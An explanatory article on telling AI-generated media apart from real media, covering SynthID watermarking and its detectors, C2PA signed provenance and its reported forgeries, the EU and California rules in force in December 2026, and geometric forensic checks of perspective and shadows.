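*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built the image version of its SynthID watermark. In one test, the team added the watermark to real photographs and measured how well a watermark reader could tell them from unmarked ones. The real photographs stood in for the output of a perfect generator, on which passive detection could do no better than guessing. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the reader recognised 99.72% of the marked photographs even after harsh alterations. The total variation distance between marked and unmarked photographs was therefore at least 0.996.

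### A separate encoder and decoder

SynthID consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a nearly identical copy that contains the mark. The decoder examines any picture and gives a score for whether the mark is present. Neither depends on the generator, so Google can use one encoder for all its image models and replace a model without changing the mark. Other methods add the mark during generation, which can avoid any loss of quality but ties the mark to one generator and may reduce the variety of its pictures.

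Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is an image, f is the encoder and g is the decoder. τ is a random alteration, such as compression, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. d measures how different two images look, and ε is the largest difference allowed. A larger ε makes the watermark harder to destroy but easier to see.

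No formula matches human judgement closely enough to decide whether a watermark is invisible, so Gowal and colleagues relied on people. Team members compared marked and unmarked copies side by side, and the watermark was good enough if they picked the marked copy 40% to 60% of the time. Outside raters viewed one image at a time and looked for flaws. Logos, smooth gradients and pixel art are among the hardest images to mark invisibly. A service can choose to leave nearly uniform images unmarked, so some images from a participating generator may have no watermark.

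The mark can also carry a message, called the payload, which might identify the model or customer that made the picture. SynthID-O, the version for partner companies, stores 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel picture. After random alterations, the decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly. If the errors were independent, all 136 bits would be right in only 57% of pictures. SynthID therefore uses a separate score to decide whether a mark is present, and the payload can include extra bits to correct errors.

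The method is only partly public. Gowal and colleagues published the training objective, the threats they considered and detailed test results, but Google runs the system as a proprietary service. Those results are for SynthID-O, which may perform differently from the version in Google's products.

### How many matching bits are enough

A simplified test shows how a reader can decide whether a picture is marked. Suppose the mark is a secret string of 64 bits, and the reader extracts 64 bits from every picture. In an unmarked picture, each bit matches the secret one with probability ½, so on average 32 match, with a standard deviation of 4. If the reader reports a mark whenever at least 52 bits match, the probability of a false alarm is

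[C(64,52) + C(64,53) + … + C(64,64)] / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁷

where C(64,k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits match. Chance alone therefore produces a match about 2.3 times in ten million, which still means some 230 false alarms in a billion unmarked images.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more of the marks that processing has damaged. The last two columns assume that each bit of a marked picture has a 10% or 20% chance of being wrong.

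| Matches required | False alarms per billion unmarked images | Marks found, 10% errors | Marks found, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 64 | 39,000 | 99.98% | 87% |
| 52 of 64 | 230 | 99% | 48% |
| 56 of 64 | 0.3 | 81% | 8% |

These figures depend on the bits being independent. If the 64 bits came in 32 pairs whose members always agreed, 26 matching pairs would be enough to reach 52, and false alarms would rise from 230 to about 270,000 per billion. Gowal and colleagues note that earlier research had already found that the bits usually don't behave like fair coin flips. They therefore recommend comparing a picture's score with the scores of pictures known to be unmarked:

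p = (1 + number of unmarked reference images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

n is the number of reference images. If 99 of 999,999 score at least as high as the questioned picture, p is 0.0001. Flagging only pictures with a p of at most 0.0001 then keeps the false positive rate to 0.01%, provided that the reference images resemble the pictures people check. The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a claim of 2.3 false alarms in ten million would need about 4.4 million reference images. A similar comparison with marked images lets a service decline to answer when a score is unclear.

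### Compression, cropping and other ordinary edits

Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O with other watermarks on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of alteration, including noise, colour changes, rotation and added text. The table shows the share of watermarks detected at a 0.1% false positive rate for SynthID-O, Meta's WAM and StegaStamp (a method from 2020).

| Alteration | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
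|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.6% | 72.5% |
| All kinds, harshest setting | 99.72% | 83.4% | 66.7% |
| Rotation and other spatial changes, harshest setting | 99.97% | 76.0% | 15.6% |
| Several alterations combined, harshest setting | 98.06% | 56.0% | 27.5% |

StegaStamp withstood noise perfectly but not spatial changes, so a watermark that survives one kind of edit can fail on another. The comparison probably favours SynthID-O, because its developers chose the alterations and trained it to withstand such changes. The 0.1% false positive rate is far too high for checking everything on a large platform, since a billion unmarked images would produce a million false alarms. That rate was set for comparing methods, and Google's public detector may use a stricter one.

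In July 2026, Reuters found that Meta's checker for pictures from its Muse Image models also missed some of them after cropping (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*).

SynthID also marks audio and video by embedding a signal in the sound waveform and the video frames, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*. Long recordings are harder to handle because an editor may insert a few seconds of generated material into an hour of real footage. Gowal and colleagues leave partly marked files to future work, and their published tests cover only still images.

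### Wider use and public checking tools

In October 2025, Gowal and colleagues reported that SynthID had marked over 10 billion images and video frames. A month later, Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* put the total at over 20 billion items. Constantin reports that by October 2026 the company's count was more than 180 billion images and videos, along with 240,000 years of audio. The three figures cover slightly different things, but they are strong evidence that use has grown quickly.

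OpenAI adopted SynthID on 19 May 2026 for images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company uses the watermark alongside signed metadata, which can hold more information but often gets lost when someone uploads a file or takes a screenshot. OpenAI extended the watermark to supported audio on 31 July.

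People can check a file with either company's tools. OpenAI's checking page accepts images, audio files and PDFs, but checks only for signals from OpenAI's products. OpenAI also offers developers an automated check that gives separate results for an image's metadata and watermark, with no overall verdict.

Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The detector recognises media from partners including OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and will soon recognise Apple's, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. Google's checks in Search, Chrome and its Gemini chatbot handle more than a million requests a day, according to Constantin. At the error rate of the simplified test, a million unmarked files a day would produce about one false alarm every four days.

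Tools that look for the same kind of watermark may cover different generators. Before the public detector opened, Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* warned that Gemini could recognise only content from Google's own tools, although other companies had begun to use SynthID. Gemini could therefore return a negative result for a ChatGPT picture that contained a SynthID mark.

### What a negative result means

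A negative result can have several causes. A camera may have taken the picture, or a generator that the tool doesn't cover may have made it. A generator it does cover may have left the picture unmarked, or later processing may have destroyed the mark. OpenAI says its tool reports no firm conclusion when it finds no signal.

A negative result is stronger evidence that a picture is not generated when more generated images carry a mark the tool can read. Suppose a generated image has a probability m of carrying such a mark, and photographs almost never trigger the tool. After a negative result, the odds that the picture is generated are 1 − m times what they were before. If m is 0.9, the odds fall by a factor of ten. If m is 0.3, they fall by only 30%, so a picture that had a 50% chance of being generated still has a 41% chance.

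We can't calculate m by counting marked images, because nobody knows how many unmarked ones people have generated. The value of m also depends on who made the picture. Anyone can run an open-weight generator such as Stable Diffusion on their own computer without adding a mark. For someone who chooses an unmarked generator, m is 0, and a negative result is no evidence that the picture is real. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* likewise notes that OpenAI's measures have no effect on pictures from companies that don't take part.

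iMagazine's *Detektor SynthID od Google to pułapka. Da złośliwym aktorom najlepszy certyfikat autentyczności* (2026), a Polish commentary, argues that public checking tools could make deception easier. Many people will take "no SynthID found" to mean that a picture is real, and a forger can point to the official result as proof. This is a serious risk, and the wording of a negative result should make clear which generators the tool covers.

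Some people who spread political fakes use tools that watermark their output. The commentary therefore goes too far when it calls the detector useless against deliberate disinformation on the grounds that professional deceivers don't use Gemini or ChatGPT. In September 2026, a picture circulated that appeared to show the British home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, wearing a keffiyeh as a headscarf. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) identified it as a fake from its SynthID mark, which showed that it was made with OpenAI's tools. The golf-course pictures of Donald Trump had the same kind of mark, and two passive detectors had classified them as real.

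### Five politicians' images

Two weeks after Google's public detector opened, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported on 21 October 2026 that it had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images denied this, and Full Fact said the images appeared to be real. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

Random false alarms are an unlikely explanation if the detector's error rate is close to that of the simplified test, which would need about 22 million unmarked pictures to produce five. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, 5,000 pictures would be enough. Errors can also be systematic. Samsung and Apple phones add patterns that cause false matches between camera fingerprints, and some feature of ordinary photographs could in principle raise a watermark score too. A calibration set with few photographs with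 that feature wouldn't reveal the problem.

Light editing could also produce these results without any error in the decoder. SynthID's encoder processes the whole picture, so a photograph brightened or tidied up with a participating AI tool can carry the same mark as an image generated from scratch. The person who posts it may honestly deny using AI if a colleague or an app made the change. The denials are therefore good evidence that the scenes were real, but weaker evidence that no AI tool had touched the files.

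Constantin pointed out on the day of the launch that the detector doesn't distinguish between files that AI made and files that it only edited. A reader who sees "made or edited with Google AI" beside a politician's photograph may reasonably suspect a fabrication, even if the only change was to the lighting.

The original camera files would help to separate these explanations. If the detector flags an original that no AI tool has processed, the decoder has made a mistake. If it flags only the posted version, somebody probably used an AI tool in between, and the main fault is that the label does not distinguish a retouched photograph from an invented one. A stricter threshold might reduce the decoder's mistakes, but the label would still need clearer wording for lightly edited photographs.

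Some earlier errors came from the chatbot that reported the result. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) found in July 2026 that Gemini appeared to mix up SynthID results within a single chat, and contradicted its earlier answer about the same video file. The Intercept (2026) also got conflicting answers from Gemini about a photograph of an arrest that the White House had posted, after Google had confirmed that SynthID detected a mark in it. Google explains that Gemini combines the SynthID check with its own reasoning. A wrong answer in a chat therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the decoder misread the file. A separate detector page removes this source of error.

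### Deliberate removal and forged marks

Ordinary edits damage watermarks by accident, but some people try to remove them. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, notes that internet users have created tools that they claim can remove SynthID marks. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they focused on making the most important attacks difficult and expensive. They expected that researchers and attackers could use other generative models to rebuild a picture and weaken its mark, and they made sure that SynthID withstood weak, readily available versions of this attack. Their published detection rates only cover everyday alterations, so they don't show how SynthID performs against a determined attacker.

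An attacker has a better chance with the decoder itself, which they can study to learn exactly what it responds to, than with a public checking page that shows only its answers. Google can limit queries and keep the networks secret, which is one argument against publishing the method in full, but secrecy also makes the company's claims harder for outsiders to test.

Google can improve the decoder at any time, but it can't change the watermark in a picture already in circulation. A weakness in an old encoder therefore remains in all the pictures that encoder marked.

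A forged mark can make a real photograph look AI-generated, so a politician could use one to discredit an embarrassing picture. To prevent people from copying marks between images, Gowal and colleagues trained the encoder to make each mark depend on the picture's content. They also suggest keeping a database of numerical descriptions of generated images. A picture would then count as generated only if it had the right payload and resembled an image in the database. The database can't grow without limit, because storage costs would rise and unrelated pictures would more often resemble something in it.

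Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved a general limit on watermarks in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023). They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without noticeably lowering the quality of the output. Such a watermark can't exist if two assumptions hold:

- The attacker can judge how good an output is as a response to a given prompt.
- The attacker can make random changes that often preserve quality, and a feasible number of these changes can lead to almost any other good response.

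Under these assumptions, the attacker can obtain a response that is close to a random choice from all the good ones. A watermark detector that rarely raises false alarms must leave most good responses unflagged, so it probably won't flag this one. The proof applies even if the attacker doesn't know the secret key or the watermarking method.

The first assumption is easy to accept for images, since people and many existing models can judge them. The second is harder to verify, because nobody can list all the good pictures for a prompt and check that small changes connect them. The result also guarantees only that the unmarked picture will suit the prompt as well as the original did, not that it will keep every detail. A forger who needs a particular face in a particular pose may therefore not be able to use it.

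Even if both assumptions hold, a watermark can still expose fakes whose makers don't try to remove it. In the summer of 2026, a picture spread on Reddit and X that appeared to show US senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the mark survived screenshots across platforms, and that the fact-checking site Snopes used it to confirm the picture was AI-generated. Whoever made the picture apparently hadn't removed the mark or chosen a generator without one. Such cases show that carelessness is common enough for watermarks to be useful, but not how common it is, because they exclude fakes without a readable mark.

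## Signed records of where a file came from

SynthID marks files that pass through a participating AI tool, so it doesn't help a photographer show that a picture is real. A signed record can accompany a photograph as well as a generated image. It is a set of statements about how a file was made and edited, usually stored inside the file and protected by a digital signature. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that calls these records Content Credentials. Checking a record doesn't involve judging whether the pixels look real, so better generators don't make it harder. A badly designed camera or a careless platform can still make the record useless.

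### One photograph, three signatures

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that follows the standard. The camera first computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. A typical hash has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody can realistically make a different picture with the same hash.

The camera then adds statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the time. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification calls these assertions. One of them contains the hash, which ties the record to this file. The camera combines the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera.

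A toy version of RSA, one of the signature methods in use, shows how this works. Suppose the number to sign is 5, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The camera raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 14 to the 3rd power and dividing by 33, which leaves 5 again. If a forger swaps in a picture whose number is 6, the check fails, and the forger needs the private key to make a new signature. Anyone could work out the private key when the public key uses a number as small as 33, so real systems use numbers about 600 digits long.

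The record also includes a certificate, in which a trusted organisation confirms who holds the key. Without it, a forger could create a new pair of keys and claim to be a camera company.

A picture editor now crops and brightens the photograph, so the camera's hash no longer matches the file. The editing program therefore adds a second record, which contains a new hash, a list of the edits and the camera's record, and signs it with its own key. The news site shrinks the picture for its web page and adds a third record in the same way.

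To check the picture, a reader opens it in a checking tool, which starts with the newest record. The tool checks the signature, the time stamp and whether anyone has revoked the certificate, and then checks the assertions. It repeats this for the earlier records and finally compares the picture with the newest hash.

The camera signed the full-size original, but the reader has only the small, cropped copy, so they have to trust the editing program and the news site to have accurately recorded how one became the other. If someone had tampered with the editing program so that it added a boat to the street without listing the change, all three signatures would still be valid. Apple (2026) criticises C2PA for this, arguing that an attacker can compromise any step in the editing chain and the viewer can't tell. A newsroom can reduce this risk by also publishing the signed original.

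A valid record shows whose keys signed it and that the newest version of the file hasn't changed since it was signed. It doesn't show that the scene was genuine. C2PA states that its credentials don't indicate whether the information in a record is true. A street in a signed photo could be a film set, or a flood could have happened five years before the date in the caption.

### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

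In August 2025, a Nikon firmware update added C2PA signing to the Z6III camera. Owners could request a certificate from Nikon's cloud service and load it onto the camera. Eight days after the release, Nikon confirmed a fault, according to the customer notice in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. Photographer Adam Horshack had shown that the camera could sign a picture it hadn't taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes a later demonstration in which the signed file was an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image.

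The camera's software had let the wrong picture reach the signing step, which gave it a valid signature even though nobody had broken the signature method.

Nikon suspended the service and announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. The suspension kept new users from getting certificates, but PetaPixel reports that existing users could keep signing pictures as long as they didn't connect their cameras to Nikon's cloud. Revocation also works only if the tools that verify pictures check for it, and heise online's *Photo news* found that some websites still accepted the false pictures. C2PA's software includes code for checking revocation, so those websites evidently weren't using that code.

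Revocation also affects honest photographers. If a camera has signed 5,000 real pictures and one forgery, revoking its certificate removes the proof from all of them. A checking tool could keep accepting signatures with a trusted time stamp from before the problem began, but none from the Z6III would qualify, because it had the fault from the day it could first sign pictures.

### Signing inside the sensor

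Apple addresses this kind of fault by signing the picture before most of the phone's software can touch it. In September 2026 it introduced Reference Image, an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that each sensor creates its own private key in the factory and never releases it. In this mode the sensor signs its raw data, so an attacker who takes over the phone's operating system can't substitute another picture before the signing.

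Software has to turn raw sensor data into a viewable picture, for example by estimating the other two colours at each pixel, which records only one. If the user asks for a Reference Image, the phone sends the signed data to Apple's servers, which check the signature, do the minimum processing and sign the result with Apple's key. The user also keeps an ordinary version and can edit it freely. Anyone who doubts the edited picture can compare it with the Reference Image.

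The system also limits when the picture could have been taken. The phone gets a signed time token from Apple about every 15 minutes on average. If the picture's signed data includes a token from 14:00, the phone must have taken the picture after 14:00, because the token didn't exist before then. After the capture, the phone requests another token. If that one is from 14:20, the phone took the picture between 14:00 and 14:20. A phone that has been offline for two days can only give a much wider range.

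Apple expects that some attacks may succeed anyway. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes Apple's plan to revoke either a single photograph or everything from one sensor, so one forgery need not invalidate all of a photographer's genuine pictures. Apple also uses an AI model to check whether the raw data looks as if it came from one of its sensors, which is a form of passive detection. Apple keeps the model's workings secret, which Gregory considers defensible because publishing the details would help attackers.

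Signing in a phone's software is more exposed to attack. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-generated image that a public checking site accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. The app has the highest security rating that C2PA now defines, so a high rating does not rule out forgery. Apple's design should be harder to attack in this way, but phones that use it have been on sale for less than three months.

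### Who can sign a picture

So far, few people can use the strongest systems. Apple's system works on only two new phones, covers only the main camera and is off by default. Google has built C2PA into its Pixel camera and photo editor, so ordinary phone users can sign their photos.

Sony, which has co-chaired C2PA, signs pictures as the camera takes them, according to its *Camera Authenticity Solution*. As of December 2026, the service covers JPEG and raw still images but not video. It was first aimed at news organisations, but Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that individual photographers can now buy a licence for compatible cameras. A bystander who films a disaster on an older phone cannot sign the footage this way.

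### Cameras pointed at a screen

Even a perfectly secure camera will sign a photograph of a screen showing a generated picture. The record is accurate, since the camera did capture that light at that time, but a viewer may believe the pictured scene was real. Better cryptography cannot prevent this, so the camera needs evidence about the shape of what is in front of it.

Sony offers a check for whether the subject was three-dimensional. One way to make such a check is to measure the distance Z to each point in the picture. For any flat surface, even a tilted one,

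1/Z = αx + βy + γ

where x and y are the point's position in the picture and α, β and γ are constants. If the left edge of a tilted screen is 40 cm from the camera and the right edge is 60 cm away, 1/Z is 2.5 on the left and 1.67 on the right. Halfway across the picture it must be 2.08, which is a distance of 48 cm. If the distances all fit this formula closely, the camera is facing something flat. A person standing 2 metres away in front of a wall at 4 metres doesn't fit, because 1/Z jumps from 0.5 to 0.25 at the person's outline.

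The result needs interpretation. An authentic photograph of a painting or document would fail the check because its subject is also flat, while a photograph of actors in a staged scene would pass.

InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same objection to Apple's system soon after its release. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis checks for photographed screens, a check that other apps for verified photography have made for some time.

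### Records lost on upload

Most people see pictures and videos after a platform has processed them, and that processing often removes the record. In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight major social platforms. All eight removed the record, according to the article's text in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would see it. Several of these companies had promised to make such records visible.

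A record can also disappear before anyone uploads the file. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* found that a video from OpenAI's Sora kept or lost its credentials depending on how the user saved it.

One remedy for platforms stripping metadata is to store a copy of the record in a database and put the record's identification number in a watermark. A checking tool can then read the number from the pixels and look up the record. C2PA calls this kind of link a soft binding, and it calls a hash a hard binding.

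A soft binding is weaker evidence. The platform has usually resized or compressed the picture, so its hash no longer matches the one in the record. Someone then has to compare the picture with the stored version to see whether anything important has changed. A forger who managed to copy the watermark onto another picture could also make the tool retrieve the wrong record, and this comparison would be the main protection against that.

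### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way as artificially generated or manipulated. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) lists images, audio, video and text as covered. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies with systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, which has just passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate*.

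Article 50(4) separately requires organisations that use generators to label deepfakes and some generated texts on matters of public interest. The Act doesn't apply this duty to personal, non-professional use, so this article doesn't require a private person to label a deepfake posted as a joke.

The Act leaves the choice of marking method open. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, from June 2026, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can show more simply that they comply with the Act. Their main commitments are to add both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and to give the public a free way to check for their marks (IPTC, 2026). IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that currently meets the metadata requirements. According to Freshfields, a single kind of mark is enough for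 text and for AI built into some closed physical products.

Signatories also agree to keep any marks already in a file that someone feeds into their AI system. This promise wouldn't have prevented the losses in the Washington Post test, because it covers AI companies that transform a file, not platforms that only host it.

California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI generator companies to put hidden information about a file's origin in the images, video and audio their tools produce, and to offer a free tool for checking it. Assembly Bill 853, signed in October 2025, postponed these requirements by seven months and added rules for platforms and cameras. Large platforms must let users inspect a file's origin data and must not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. Makers of new cameras and phones must give users the option of including this data.

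| Date | Rule | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU, Article 50(2) | Providers of new generators |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Large generator companies |
| 2 December 2026 | EU, Article 50(2) | Providers of generators already on the market |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large online platforms |
| 2 February 2027 | EU code (voluntary) | Signatories, who must make their checking tools work together |
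| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras and phones |

In December 2026, both laws require marks on generated files, but neither yet requires cameras to sign photographs, and both have little effect on open-weight generators that people run at home.

### False confidence

Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that such systems may leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in content marked as genuine. Buchanan's forgery supports part of this argument, because a viewer who relied on the checking site would have been more certain of something false than one who had only looked at the picture. The forgery doesn't show how often this happens or whether it outweighs the cases in which a signature helps.

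The strength of a signature as evidence depends on what share of real pictures and what share of fakes have one. Suppose 2% of real photographs and 0.01% of fakes carry a valid camera signature. A signature then lowers the odds that a picture is fake by a factor of 200. But people who forge important pictures have more reason to obtain a signature. If, among disputed pictures, 1% of fakes and still 2% of real photographs have one, a signature only halves the odds.

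In either case, a missing signature is very weak evidence of a fake, since it raises the odds by about 2% at most. A missing AI label is also weak evidence that a file isn't AI-generated, for the same reasons that a negative SynthID result is.

Defenders of C2PA can fairly reply that the standard was never meant to certify the truth. But that reply is only useful if the on-screen wording makes the same limit clear. "Signed by this camera, no later changes found" describes what the tool has checked, whereas a green tick beside "authentic" can lead users to make the mistake Ziv describes.

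### People who can't or won't sign

If signing becomes common, people will have better reason to distrust unsigned pictures. If 90% of real photographs were signed, but still only 1% of fakes, a missing signature would raise the odds that a picture is fake about tenfold. That would hurt a witness who took a real picture on an old phone that can't sign it, and the people who most need to be believed may be the least able to buy a new device.

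The usual answer is to make signing available to more people. Gregory works at WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helped build an early app for verified photographs and videos, now called ProofMode. Apps like this can run on phones without special sensors, but they rely more on the phone's software, which makes them somewhat less secure. Editors can also help by seeking other evidence for an unsigned picture instead of treating it as a probable fake.

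Signing can also put photographers at risk. A record may include a name or a location, and even a certificate without a name could let someone link pictures taken with the same camera. Anyone who traced one picture to a person documenting abuses by the police or an army could then trace the others too. C2PA makes information about the creator optional, and under the EU code, companies should leave out private details unless they are strictly necessary or the user asks for them.

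Apple goes further by putting the same signature on every Reference Image, so outsiders can't tell whether two came from the same phone. Developers quoted by InfoQ object that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Apple replies that even its own staff can't see the pictures its servers process, and that outside experts can inspect the software. Most photographers can't inspect it themselves, so in practice they have to trust Apple and those experts to keep their pictures from being publicly linked.

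## Geometry, coded light and outside evidence

Most pictures have no signature, and some photographers have good reason not to add one. Investigators can still check whether the scene in an unsigned picture could have existed by testing it against the laws of perspective, looking for a pattern that somebody hid in the room's lighting, or searching for evidence outside the file.

Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, helped develop many of the geometric checks. Longreads (2026), summarising a profile in *Science*, reports that a forgery from the 2004 US presidential campaign drew him to physics. It showed John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, next to the actress Jane Fonda.

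### Parallel lines

If a point is X metres to the right of a camera, Y metres above it and Z metres in front of it, its position in the picture, measured from the centre, is

(fX/Z, fY/Z)

where f is the focal length in pixels. Both coordinates shrink with distance, so parallel lines that run away from the camera draw together in the picture. If someone extends them far enough, they all meet at one vanishing point.

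Suppose f is 1,000 and the camera is 2 metres above a tiled kitchen floor. Two joints between the tiles run straight ahead, 1 metre to the left and 1 metre to the right. At a distance of 4 metres they appear at (−250, −500) and (250, −500), and at 10 metres at (−100, −200) and (100, −200). Both lines lead to the vanishing point at (0, 0). The edge of a worktop runs parallel to the joints, 1 metre above the floor and 3 metres to the right. At the same two distances it appears at (750, −250) and (300, −100), so it also leads to (0, 0). If a generator puts the far end of the worktop 50 pixels too low, at (300, −150), few viewers would notice, but the extended edge misses the vanishing point by 81 pixels.

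Two lines that aren't parallel in the picture always meet somewhere, so a test needs at least three. The analyst looks for the point v that minimises

E(v) = Σ [nᵢ · (v − pᵢ)]²

where pᵢ is a point on line i and nᵢ is a direction at right angles to it. Each term is the squared distance from v to one line. If even the best point is far from some of the lines, they can't be images of parallel edges. Small misses prove nothing, because lenses bend lines slightly and nobody marks an edge perfectly. An error of 1 pixel at one end of a 100-pixel edge grows to about 10 pixels when the analyst extends the line by 1,000.

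Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, applied this test to 25 kitchens made by DALL·E 2. In the published examples, the floor tiles were accurate to within a few pixels, but the worktops did not share the floor's vanishing point. In all 25 kitchens, the perspective was right locally but wrong across the room.

### Shadows and reflections

A lamp, the corner of a box and the shadow of that corner lie on one straight line in the scene. A camera records straight lines as straight lines, so a line from the shadow through the corner must also pass through the lamp's position in the picture, even if that position is outside the frame. The same is true of the sun.

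Suppose a picture shows three posts in sunlight, with the sun at (0, 900), above the top of the picture. The first post has its top at (−300, 100) and the tip of its shadow at (−375, −100). The second has its top at (200, 100) and its tip at (250, −100). For both posts, a line from the tip of the shadow through the top of the post leads to the sun. The third post has its top at (400, 100), so its shadow should end at (500, −100). If a generator draws this shadow parallel to the second one, it ends at (450, −100), and the line passes 200 pixels to the right of the sun. Perspective makes the parallel shadows cast by sunlight spread apart or draw together in a picture, but the generator's version may look more natural because people know that the shadows are parallel.

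When the sun is behind the camera, the lines meet in the lower half of the picture plane, and the object and its shadow swap order along each line. The test also assumes one dominant light, so in a room with several lamps an analyst first has to work out which lamp cast which shadow.

Farid tested 25 DALL·E 2 pictures of three cubes on a sunny pavement, and none had shadows consistent with a single light source. Lines joining objects to their reflections should share a vanishing point, but in 22 of 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur and a mirror, the reflection was so wrong that he didn't need to measure it.

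Shading gave a less clear result. A companion paper, *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (Farid, 2022), estimated the light falling on grey spheres from their bright and dark sides. The median lighting of 50 generated spheres agreed fairly well with that of 50 photographed ones (R² = 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was weaker between spheres in the same generated picture (R² from 0.54 to 0.69). But the first figure compares medians, which smooth out individual errors, while the second compares single spheres. Without the same test on photographs of several spheres, it is hard to know how much of the disagreement came from the generator.

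### Classifiers that see only geometry

Drawing lines by hand takes too long for large collections. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) therefore trained classifiers on geometric features. They captioned real photographs of rooms and streets, then generated new pictures from the captions. To exclude pictures with obvious traces in their colour or texture, they trained an ordinary detector on pixels and concentrated on the images it misclassified or could not classify confidently.

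Three further classifiers used geometric information instead of pixels. One used the outlines of objects and their shadows, another used a map of how each part of the picture was oriented towards the horizon and vanishing points, and the third used only line segments. Their AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.97. On images for which the pixel detector had an AUC of 0.51, the best geometric classifier reached 0.82 indoors and 0.84 outdoors. The classifiers were trained on images from one generator, Kandinsky 3, but also detected images from DALL·E 3, Firefly, PixArt-α and SDXL. They failed on images from DeepFloyd IF, which required a classifier trained on that generator.

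At least one of the three classifiers flagged 97.8% of 19,588 difficult indoor images from SDXL. This figure overstates how well they work together, because flagging an image whenever any one classifier does also produces the most false alarms.

Geometry can be unusual without being impossible. A classifier might learn that generated rooms face the camera squarely more often than real ones, which is consistent with optics and is part of the ideal framing of generated pictures. Sarkar and colleagues found that their classifiers often responded to areas with real errors, such as two chairs with shadows from different lights. But the classifiers still use a statistical tell, which could fade like the others.

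More recent tests examine video, where geometry has to stay consistent from frame to frame. In *Grab-3D*, Chen, Karaoglu and Gevers (2025) tracked vanishing points in footage of rooms where nothing moved. The points moved smoothly in real videos and jittered in generated ones. They trained their detector on videos from Wan 2.2 and CogVideoX and tested it on videos from generators including Sora 2, Veo 3 and Runway Gen-4. It beat earlier detectors by 11.8% in average precision.

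That gain may not carry over to disputed footage. The three newest commercial models supplied only 304 of the 1,346 generated test videos, and none of the scenes was supposed to contain people or moving objects. The method also needs the camera's focal length. Chen and colleagues took it from the real video on which they had based each generated one, but a suspicious clip from social media has no such counterpart.

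*Measuring 3D Spatial Geometric Consistency in Dynamic Video Generation* (Dou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates the camera's movement separately from several parts of the background. In a real video, the estimates from a wall and the floor, for example, should agree. In videos from recent generators, they still often disagreed.

For still images, much of the recent evidence consists of single examples. PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated 'Photo'* (2025) shows a generated picture of four kneeling captives that has no coherent vanishing point. Such examples are chosen to illustrate an error, so they can't show how common it is.

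### What a contradiction proves

Suppose an analyst can find a contradiction in 30% of a generator's pictures, and measurement errors produce an apparent one in 1% of real photographs. Finding a contradiction then makes the odds that a picture is generated 30 times as high. Finding none multiplies them by 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71, a small change. If the generator improves until the analyst can find a contradiction in only 5% of its pictures, finding one still multiplies the odds by 5, while finding none multiplies them by 0.96.

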